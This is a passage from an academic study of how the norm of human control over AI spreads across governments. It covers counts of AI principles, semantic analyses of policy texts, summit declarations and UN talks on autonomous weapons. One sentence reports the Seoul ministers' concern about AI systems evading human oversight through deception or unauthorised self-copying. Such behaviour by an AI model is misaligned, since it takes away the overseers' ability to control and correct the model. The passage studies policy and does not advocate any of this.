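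A norm stripped of its substance can also be worse than none, because a government can point to it when critics ask for the full version. If many governments remove different parts of the same norm, their versions may have very little in common. One might drop the outside inspectors, another the deadline and a third the penalty, and all three could still sign a joint declaration in favour of the principle.

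The reply is that if no one adapts a norm, no one at home will defend it. Humanitarian intervention attracted no local advocates in Southeast Asia, and even the two politicians who borrowed from it felt they had to soften it. Acharya also cites two campaigns that Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied. In Kenya in the 1930s, a campaign against female circumcision failed because nationalists considered the practice part of their culture and identity. In China, a campaign against foot-binding succeeded because reformers already wanted to improve the position of women to strengthen the nation. Acharya adds that localization may lead to a fuller change as people get used to a borrowed idea and resist it less, though he does not claim that it must.

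These examples support grafting much better than pruning. The Chinese reformers won local defenders for the campaign against foot-binding by connecting it to a national cause, and they did not have to tolerate a milder form of the practice. Surin pruned nearly everything coercive from his proposal but still lost, because ASEAN had no norm to graft it onto. These few cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that advocates should accept a wide range of reasons from governments for adopting a norm while being reluctant to weaken what it requires.

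### Four questions about a rewritten norm

Four questions help to distinguish a localized norm from one adopted in name only: what core duty survives, what the local authors removed, what they added, and whether any decision depends on the resulting version.

It is best to write down the core duty, stating who must do what, before reading the local version. Otherwise, an analyst may mistake whatever survived for the core. Comparing the original and local texts line by line shows what was pruned from the norm and what was grafted onto it. New reasons and new vocabulary are usually harmless, but a grafted exception can cancel the duty.

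The last question requires evidence about behaviour. A decision depends on the norm if an official, company or court would have decided differently without it, for example by granting a licence instead of refusing it. Without this question, the test would miss decoupling, which cannot be detected from the text alone.

An invented clause about highly capable AI reads, "A developer may not release a highly capable AI system until people who did not build it have shown in a test that they can stop it." The core duty is that developers must not release a system that hasn't passed this test. Two imaginary countries adapt the clause.

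In Country A, a single party controls the government and the courts. Its version of the norm reads: "AI must serve the people and remain under control at all times. A developer may not release a highly capable AI system until the ministry has shown in a test that it can stop the system. The ministry may also refuse release to protect public order."

Country B has elected governments, independent courts and a strong dislike of regulation. Its version reads: "A free people must remain in control of its technology. Developers should take reasonable steps to ensure that they can stop highly capable AI systems, and should publish a description of those steps."

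| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| What core duty survives? | Developers must not release a system before it passes a test | None, since developers may release an untested system |
| What did the authors prune? | The guarantee that the testers did not build the system | The test, the outside testers and the ban on release |
| What did they graft on? | Service to the people, the ministry's authority and a power to refuse release for the sake of public order | Freedom, the developer's own judgement and a request to publish |
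| Does any decision depend on the result? | Release does, if the ministry really tests systems and refuses those that fail | Nothing in the text makes any decision depend on it |

Judging by the text alone, Country A has localized the clause, because it added language about serving the people but kept the duty. Country B has adopted the clause in name only, since its language about freedom does not make up for the missing duty. Country A's version also increases state control, but that alone does not make it a weaker rule about stopping AI systems.

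Evidence about practice could reverse this judgement. Suppose the ministry in Country A owns the largest developer and approves all its systems within an hour, without running the test. The system's developers are then in effect approving it themselves, which the pruned guarantee would have prevented. The ministry has decoupled the written duty from practice.

Suppose a system in Country B causes damage because the company that developed it could not shut it down. The victims sue, and a court orders the company to pay because it had not taken the steps it described in public. Other companies then begin to test their systems and delay the release of those that fail. The published descriptions now affect companies' decisions, although the clause still contains no duty to test.

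Refusals in Country A would not settle the matter either. If the ministry blocked five systems in a year because they criticised the party, the clause would have affected five decisions, but only through the exception for public order. To show that the duty to test mattered, a researcher would have to find a system that the ministry refused, or a developer held back, because no human could stop the system.

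## How widely the principle of human control is written into policy documents

A researcher has to find out which governments have written down the principle of human control before asking how they rewrote it. Scholars began counting documents that contain the principle in about 2019, when companies and ministries were rapidly publishing lists of AI principles. Later researchers examined the words that surround a principle. Governments have also signed joint texts, which researchers can use to make a rougher count of states instead of documents.

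### Early counts of AI principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents from governments, companies, professional bodies and charities, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. They thought that agreement was emerging on these five, but found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to put it into practice.

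Human control is not one of the eleven categories Jobin and colleagues use. The closest is freedom and autonomy, which appears in 34 documents, but it covers consent, self-determination and freedom from surveillance, so it is mostly about people's control over their own lives. The sample still contained a good deal about controlling machines, including a report by the French data protection authority called *How can humans keep the upper hand?* Jobin and colleagues mention oversight as a way to achieve transparency and prevent harm, and they put the right to challenge a decision under justice. Under responsibility, they record a disagreement about whether humans should always bear the ultimate responsibility for what machines do. Because they spread the subject over four categories, they give no total for it.

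*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted the principles in 36 documents into eight themes. One theme, "human control of technology", appeared in 69 per cent of the documents, or about 25. It included demands that a person review automated decisions and that people be able to opt out of them, as well as general statements that humans should stay in charge. It tied for the least common of the eight themes, while fairness appeared in every document.

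The 69 per cent figure shows how much a count depends on the categories researchers choose, rather than a sudden rise in concern, since the two studies came out within a year of each other and covered some of the same documents. A document recommending only an opt-out from automated decisions would count the same as one recommending human control of all AI.

The samples also limit how far these figures generalise. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Jobin and colleagues accepted documents only in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 34 of the 84. No African or South American country appears except through international organisations, and no Chinese issuer appears. Only 26 documents came from government agencies or organisations of governments, which matters for studying a norm among states.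 The list also counts some issuers more than once, with three annual reports from the American institute AI Now and two editions of the same guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE.

Tidjon and Khomh (2022) tried to cover more of the world in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*. They inspected more than 350 reports and websites, kept 100 from 2016 to 2022, and searched the principles in them for 33 keywords, including "human oversight" and "controllability". They recorded 521 hits, 167 of them from the United States and 27 from China. The gap mainly reflects how many lists of principles American organisations publish, so it does not measure how much Americans care about ethics.

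Keyword searches also match unintended words. Tidjon and Khomh searched for "safe" to find the principle of safety, but that search also matches "safeguards", which appears in the first principle of their South African example. Their 29 countries include both Amsterdam and the Netherlands.

### What the neighbours of a word reveal

Two governments can use the same word for different things, and semantic network analysis is meant to address this problem. It records which other words tend to occur near a word, rather than counting the word itself, and links words that occur together more often than chance would explain.

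Two hypothetical collections of policy documents are each cut into 1,000 short passages. "Control" occurs in 100 passages of each, so a simple count finds no difference. In the first collection, "operator" occurs in 50 passages, and 40 of these also contain "control". If the two words were unrelated, they would share only about five passages (100 × 50 ÷ 1,000). In the second collection they share only five, but "order", in the sense of public order, occurs in 50 passages and shares 40 with "control". The first collection is therefore about somebody running a machine, and the second is about keeping the peace.

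A common score for the strength of such a link is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. If p(x) is the share of passages containing word x, and p(x, y) the share containing both x and y, then

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y).

The score is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when neither appears without the other. For "control" and "operator", it is about 0.65 in the first collection and 0 in the second.

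*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang looked for the terms with the most links in each network, and for the terms closest to "safety" or its Chinese counterpart, *anquan*.

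| Texts | Term with the most links | Closest neighbours of "safety" (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High risk | Health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | Risk | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | *Anquan* | Stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23) |

They conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name. On their reading, a European official who asks whether AI is safe wants to know if a product meets standards on health and rights. An American official wants to know how likely the system is to fail, and a Chinese official wants to know whether the service might disturb social stability. They think this makes cooperation very hard even for governments that sincerely want it.

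The evidence seems thinner for the United States than for the EU or China. Guo and Zhang moved a fifteen-word window along each text and recorded which words appeared in it together. If the window advances one word at a time, as is usual, each occurrence of a word appears in fifteen windows. In the US texts, "robustness" appears in exactly fifteen windows, fourteen of which also contain "safety", as a single occurrence would produce. "Reliability" also appears in fifteen, so the American result seems to rest on one or two sentences. By comparison, "health" appears in 975 windows of the EU texts, equivalent to about 65 occurrences, and "stability" in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, equivalent to nine. The published scores also imply that the American network came from only about 2,000 windows, compared with roughly 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China.

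Even the well-supported European result has a simpler explanation. The AI Act uses "health, safety and fundamental rights" as a set phrase because the EU wrote the Act partly as a product safety law. A product law and an executive order will differ in vocabulary whether or not the two governments think differently about AI. The Chinese network also starts from a broader word than the English ones, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

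Human oversight is not among the leading terms that Guo and Zhang list, so their study bears on it only indirectly. It gives good reason to suspect that officials in Brussels and Beijing might mean different things by "control", but someone would have to run the analysis on that word to find out. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts show how governments intend to rule, which may differ from how they rule in practice.

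*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation with similar coverage, counted mentions of various topics in EU, US and Chinese texts and in IEEE's standards. Binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of the Chinese texts' mentions of regulatory approaches. This suggests a preference for law, but it does not show what the laws require.

### Regional forums and their priorities

The largest of these studies, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), does not examine the three big regulators separately. It covers 327 official documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024. The African Union issued 99 of them, ASEAN 85, the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC 72 and the G20 group of large economies 71. A language model did the first round of sorting by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

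All four forums prioritized the same ten themes, including digital transformation, education, work, climate and gender equality. Human control is not among those ten, or among the 40 themes that the researchers chart. In the African Union's documents, they counted 66 mentions of digital transformation, 30 of gender equality and 19 of AI risks. Most of these governments treated AI mainly as a development issue, at least until 2024.

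The forums' documents do include the principle of human control, but as in the study by Jobin and colleagues, it has no category of its own. Turobov and colleagues quote a 2022 APEC paper urging policymakers to keep AI "human-centric" and to consider carefully how far it should assist decisions. They classify this under transparency and interpret it to mean that human decision-makers keep the final authority.

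Their main conclusion is that forums with different rules can achieve the same result, which they call functional equivalence. This is nearly the reverse of Guo and Zhang's main conclusion. For example, APEC recommends trying out AI rules in controlled experiments, while ASEAN wants safeguards in place before anyone uses a system, but both aim to prevent discrimination. If they are right, governments could cooperate on human control without agreeing on a single procedure.

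But a shared aim doesn't establish a shared result. To show that an experiment in Peru and a safeguard in Singapore protect people equally well, someone would have to examine the decisions that came out of both, and neither study did. Documents can't support Guo and Zhang's inference from different vocabulary that governments are regulating different objects, or Turobov and colleagues' inference from common themes that different tools serve the same function.

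### Joint texts on oversight and loss of control

Joint texts avoid some of these problems because each has a list of governments that accepted it. The oldest is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first countries to sign up, which were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six others, including Argentina, Brazil and Peru.

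The current version of the OECD AI Principles calls on "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in an AI system's life, to put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The 2019 version called for a capacity for "human determination". In May 2024, governments added a clause saying that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely retire systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This is close to a duty to be able to stop an AI system, although "as appropriate" leaves considerable discretion.

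The G20, whose members include China, India and Russia, took up the OECD's principles almost at once. At Osaka in June 2019 its leaders committed to "a human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed non-binding principles drawn from the OECD text. The OECD added its clause on overriding AI systems five years later, so the G20's welcome is no evidence that China or Russia accepts that clause. "Human-centred" is also a looser idea than control. A hospital that uses AI to treat patients better is human-centred even if no doctor can overrule the software.

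United Nations texts cover almost every country. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. One of the recommendation's principles is "human oversight and determination", and it adds that people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution without a vote. The resolution encourages human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions, but covers only non-military AI. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, also without a vote. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, whose topics include human oversight.

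Loss of control entered these joint texts through a separate series of summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that listed "appropriate human oversight" among the matters to address. It also warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific than before about the danger, describing AI systems that might evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China and India joined about sixty signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. That statement praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not name loss of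 control. At New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China were again on the same list, among more than eighty governments that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. That wording does not give anyone in particular a duty to keep AI under control.

A signature is good evidence that a government was willing to be seen supporting a text, and critics can quote that text later, but it is weaker evidence that governments share a common duty. The OECD addresses the people and organisations that run AI systems, whereas the Assembly's resolution encourages governments to promote oversight, which a state could do by holding a conference. Adoption without a vote is weaker evidence still, because the governments counted as supporters include those that simply saw no reason to object.

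### Whether human oversight is cascading

The four signs of a cascade are enough adopters of the same norm, the presence of critical states, imitation, and excuses from those who violate the norm. Human oversight does best on the number of adopters. The OECD (2024) reported that 46 countries and the EU adhered to its principles. Adding the six G20 countries that were not among the original 42 adherents (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) gives at most 52 countries, still 12 short of the 64 or so that make up a third of the world's states. The UNESCO and Assembly texts take the total far beyond a third, but only by including governments that may simply have stayed silent.

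The slow growth in formal adherence is also evidence against a cascade. The OECD's principles gained four countries and the EU in five years. Growth has also been slow at the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that partnered with the OECD in 2024 to put the principles into practice. It had 44 members before Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Governments can adopt a principle without joining an international initiative, so national laws might show a faster spread.

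Human oversight has hardly any critical states. Imitation is easier to see than usual, since the G20 openly took its principles from the OECD. Of its 19 member countries at the time, 13 had adopted the OECD version a month earlier, so they were in effect repeating their agreement. The other six are more interesting because they accepted principles from an organization they did not belong to, and two of them, China and Russia, are rivals of its most powerful members. But the principles were explicitly non-binding, so accepting them committed these countries to very little.

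Policy texts cannot show how governments behave when caught breaking the norm. The benefit scandals in Australia and the Netherlands are more useful for that, because both governments had to answer for what their systems had done. But the public was angry about false debts and impoverished families, and might have been just as angry if clerks had made the same mistakes.

### Whether the norm against losing control is cascading

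Far fewer governments have endorsed a warning about loss of control. Twenty-eight countries did so at Bletchley, and Mexico and New Zealand joined them at Seoul, bringing the total to 30, fewer than half of the 64 needed. The OECD's clause on overriding AI systems has more supporters, but it applies to any harmful system, even a simple one, and does not require developers to prove anything before releasing a powerful model.

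The United States and China, the most important of the few states critical to this norm, both accepted the Bletchley warning. Since then they have not consistently signed the same documents, and the text they both accepted in New Delhi called for something much vaguer. The Cambridge researchers see value in the G20 as a place where rivals can maintain a minimum of agreement, but the United States boycotted the group's 2025 summit.

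There is also little sign that countries imitated one another. The Bletchley signatories accepted the text together, a year after ChatGPT's release had alarmed many of them at the same time. Only two countries followed at Seoul, so there is hardly any sequence of adoptions to study.

The last sign is missing because none of the summit declarations defines an act that would count as losing control of an AI system through negligence, so no government has had to deny or excuse one. The closest evidence is how governments explained their refusals to sign. Britain said that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier, and a researcher who counted its refusal as a vote against AI safety would probably be recording the opposite of its position.

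## Human control over weapons

Campaigners and diplomats have been trying since 2013 to define what would breach the norm of human control over weapons, so weapons are the best documented of the four objects of human control. In 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a text about this control, but they could not agree to make it law.

### The campaign's phrase

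The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013 it urged the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The same month, a coalition of campaign groups launched what is now Stop Killer Robots. Some of its supporters had already helped a norm gain enough support among states to spread widely, including Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against land mines.

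States began discussing human control over weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. Many liked the phrase "meaningful human control", probably in part because each could decide for itself what "meaningful" meant. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes tried to define the phrase in a 2016 paper for Article 36. They started from the view that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and added that a person who presses a button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They argued that the person needs predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to intervene, and that someone must be accountable for the result.

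Read this way, the phrase still permits a good deal of automation. A ship's crew may switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, provided they know what it will fire at and can turn it off. The phrase rules out a drone that roams a city for days choosing its own targets, as well as some weapons that have an operator.

### Rival wordings

The Pentagon adopted its own wording before the campaign began. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the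 deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in urgent cases.

American diplomats explained the choice of words in a 2018 paper for the CCW. They argued that no single level of judgement suits every situation, and that judgement over force differs from control over a weapon. Someone who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends may control the machine completely but exercise hardly any judgement. A commander who launches a missile at an enemy fleet and lets it find the ships has judged whether to use force, although nobody steers the weapon. The American wording therefore requires something that an off switch alone would not provide, but its weakness is that the Pentagon decides what is "appropriate".

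China gave a very narrow definition of the weapons it would ban. In a 2018 paper, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances or target, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. That year China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, a drone that hunts people on its own would be allowed as long as someone could switch it off. Armies have little use for a weapon they cannot stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate ones, so China would give up almost nothing under this ban. In a more useful second paper, in 2022, China called weapons with the five characteristics "unacceptable", and others acceptable if they stay under human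 control and people can suspend them at any time.

Russia accepts the principle of human control over weapons but does not accept a shared account of what it requires. Its delegate told a meeting in Geneva in September 2026 that human control helps ensure that weapons comply with the law, but that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state can hardly breach a duty if it decides for itself what the duty requires, so by Jurkovich's test Russia has endorsed a principle rather than a norm.

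In 2019 the CCW parties adopted eleven guiding principles, the first wording that all these governments shared. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another calls for "human-machine interaction" to ensure compliance with the law, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An engineer who tests the software years before a battle is interacting with the machine, so a state could satisfy this principle without anyone supervising an attack. The principles mention human control only as part of a responsible chain of command.

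### Voluntary commitments outside the CCW

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first summit. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. Nearly sixty states, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. It calls for a responsible human chain of command and for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapons.

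The largest powers then stopped endorsing the summits' documents. About sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did. The lists of signatories follow alliances fairly closely, so they are weak evidence of a norm that crosses political systems. Agreement in the CCW would be stronger evidence because its 128 parties include all the rivals.

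### The expert text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties asked their Group of Governmental Experts to write the elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. The mandate (reproduced in United Nations, 2025) required the group to work by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could become a treaty or a set of guidelines. The group met formally for thirty days over three years, and its Dutch chair kept revising a single draft.

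By the end of 2025, the draft *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) treated a weapon as autonomous if it could "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself, and should not let it significantly change its mission without human intervention.

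Under such a text, an army could still send out a drone to find and destroy radar stations. The drone would count as autonomous, and its commander would control it by limiting it before the attack to, say, twenty square kilometres, half an hour and two radars. No one would have to approve each target. The text's description of the weapons that need rules was much broader than China's five characteristics, but its requirement for control was weaker than a rule that a person must choose every target.

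Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of all parties to the convention. Some delegations were already worried about what they would have to give up to reach agreement. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported in January 2026 that language on predictability and reliability had disappeared from the draft. Belgium later warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, Reaching Critical Will's parent organisation.

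The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), although consensus strictly means that none objected. Delegates at the Geneva meeting the following week said the report included a description of autonomous weapons, some prohibitions, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of war.

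Much of the detail had gone. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the missing elements included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Italy noted that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". According to a second United Nations transcript, Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, stated for the record that the words set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had supported adoption of the draft but wanted negotiators to extend its prohibitions to weapons that target people.

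The agreement was still an advance on 2019. The parties had moved from "human-machine interaction" to control and judgement, and had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is after failing to for a decade. China probably compromised on this description, since Italy's delegate called it broad enough for further refinement, which would not fit the Chinese definition. But some states lost the practical guidance they had wanted, which would have helped them identify a violator.

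### The October vote

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members discuss disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. In October 2026, 163 states supported the resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The other 30 opposed it, abstained or did not vote.

The number of states voting for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed since the first vote. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports 164 in favour and five against in that vote, and its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 156 in favour and five against in 2025. Support that starts this high has little room to grow, so the votes cannot show a tipping point. They also commit governments to very little. The 2025 resolution called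 on the CCW to complete its text with a view to future negotiations, and a government could vote for that while rejecting any particular duty.

In the full Assembly's December 2024 vote, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution and fifteen states abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The abstainers included China, India, Israel, Iran and Türkiye, as well as Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. The last six were not generally at odds with human rights groups, but they feared or were fighting Russia and may have wanted to keep every weapon available. The United States did not oppose the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, but it voted against the 2025 resolution, as did Russia.

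### The review conference in November

The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with the experts' text to consider. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted one, according to the legal news service Jurist. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on this side. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes them all as supporters, but Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

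The United States wanted guidelines on autonomous weapons and proposed a five-year mandate for talks on a non-binding agreement. It argued that existing international law governs the use of these weapons. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument without first deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026).

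Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Israel also opposed binding rules. India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted more time for deliberation. China committed to neither side, saying that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

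Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day because it objected to the European Union's right to speak as an observer. The delegates had to meet informally all week. After a night of bargaining over a few words, they agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. In Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, points out that the text says "elaborate" rather than "negotiate", and that Russia had the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. The parties will decide whether the instrument is binding only after the experts have drafted it.

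The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for rules to preserve "meaningful human control". Thirteen years after Article 36 introduced that phrase, the CCW has adopted the words "human" and "control" but not "meaningful".

### How one state can block a hundred

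The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of its 128 parties formally objects. Russia or the United States can therefore block the treaty no matter how many other states support it. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough, and the treaty's supporters would have had them even if a dozen of the campaign's 98 states were not CCW parties.

A state can use this veto repeatedly, first against the agenda, then against the mandate, each paragraph of the text, and finally the decision to make the text binding. Each objection is also a chance to bargain. The experts' old mandate was due to expire in 2026, so if the delegates had agreed on nothing, the CCW would have had no group working on autonomous weapons in 2027. Supporters of a treaty would have lost their forum, while opponents would have kept their weapons and the existing law. The side that can accept having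 no agreement can ask for more in exchange for one, which is the advantage Bloomfield attributes to antipreneurs.

A veto in the CCW has limited force because the majority can negotiate elsewhere. The land mine campaign did so in 1997, and states that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the CCW ten years later and concluded a treaty through what became known as the Oslo process. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers want states to consider a similar step. Russia has called discussing the matter in any other forum counterproductive, which may explain why it accepted a weak mandate instead of blocking everything.

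But the majority is divided over leaving the CCW. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, cautioned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea stressed that all the major states must stay involved. A treaty outside the CCW could be stronger and quicker, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Staying in the CCW keeps these powers in the talks but lets each of them edit the text.

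### Norms made by military practice

Armies are already fielding weapons with autonomous functions while diplomats argue about wording. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that developing and using such weapons can also create norms, though research had concentrated on campaigns and public debate. Engineers, officers and operators help settle what counts as an appropriate use of force when they design a weapon, write its procedures and get used to working with it. If many armies come to treat a brief check by an operator as adequate, that standard can spread without anyone proposing or defending it. Diplomats may then write it into a text because it describes what responsible armies already do.

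Bode later examined air defence systems with Tom Watts. These systems have had automated functions for decades because an incoming missile leaves little time to think. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had only moments to question the computer's classification. Bode and Watts concluded that human control over such systems had in practice become much less meaningful, yet governments seldom discuss these systems as an autonomous weapons problem.

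The 2026 negotiations offer some support for this argument. The American delegate proposed that states exchange information on their practice, which "would directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". India suggested something similar. Such an exchange could make the rules more realistic, but the armies with the largest arsenals of autonomous weapons would have the most practice to report.

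A sceptic can reply that repeated behaviour may be only a habit, and that an army that departs from a norm may be violating it rather than making a new one. Air defence is also a special case, because governments may accept a machine that fires at missiles without accepting one that selects people as targets. If practice had replaced the public norm, armies would no longer feel a need to claim that humans make the decisions.

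The reply is convincing that a norm exists but less convincing about what it requires. An army can keep claiming that a human decides while reducing what that human does. To find out whether practice has weakened the norm, a researcher should look at what armies offer as proof of human control and whether critics accept it.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the Israeli army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

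The Israeli military disputed the account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. The following table shows whether the officers' approval would satisfy each wording if their account is true. It leaves out the law of war, which all these governments accept and which could make the strikes unlawful in any case.

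| Wording | What it requires of the person | Does a twenty-second approval pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control", as Roff and Moyes explain it | Understanding of the target and a real chance to intervene | No |
| US "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judgement about the use of force | Doubtful, but the Pentagon would decide |
| China's definition of unacceptable weapons | Nothing, if people can stop the weapon | Yes |
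| Russia's position | Whatever the state using the weapon chooses | Yes, if that state is satisfied |
| 2019 guiding principles | Responsibility for the decision and some form of interaction | Probably |
| The experts' draft of December 2025 | Nothing, because the draft covers only weapons that attack without an operator's intervention | The draft does not apply |

The American result is based on the American paper of 2018, which described almost exactly this kind of reflexive approval as an absence of judgement. The result may be surprising, since campaigners usually treat "appropriate" as the looser word. However, no outsider can enforce the paper's interpretation.

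The last row shows a gap in the draft text that states have worked on most. Under the draft, a drone that chooses its own targets would have to stay within limits on area, time and the number of attacks. If the army adds an officer who approves each target in twenty seconds, the weapon arguably falls outside the draft, and those limits no longer apply. A government could argue that such a brief approval is not an "intervention", but the draft sets no minimum for what counts as one. Negotiators could close the gap by defining intervention as a decision by someone with the time and information to refuse.

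The episode is mixed evidence about the norm. Israel insisted that people check the machine's work and did not argue that a machine may choose whom to kill, so it still thought it had to justify its conduct under the norm. Some critics rejected the speed as well as the autonomy. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* quotes one statement on Gaza that condemned the attempt to "increase the speed of violence" with AI. A sceptic of Bode and Huelss would expect that reaction. Their argument would gain support if, in the next war, "a human approved it" became a sufficient answer.

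### A cascade without the critical states

The norm of human control over weapons does much better on the four signs of a cascade than the norm against losing control of highly capable AI, but how much better depends on the version of the norm. The thin version requires humans to keep some form of control and judgement so that the use of a weapon complies with existing law, while the demanding version has states accept binding prohibitions and limits on autonomous weapons.

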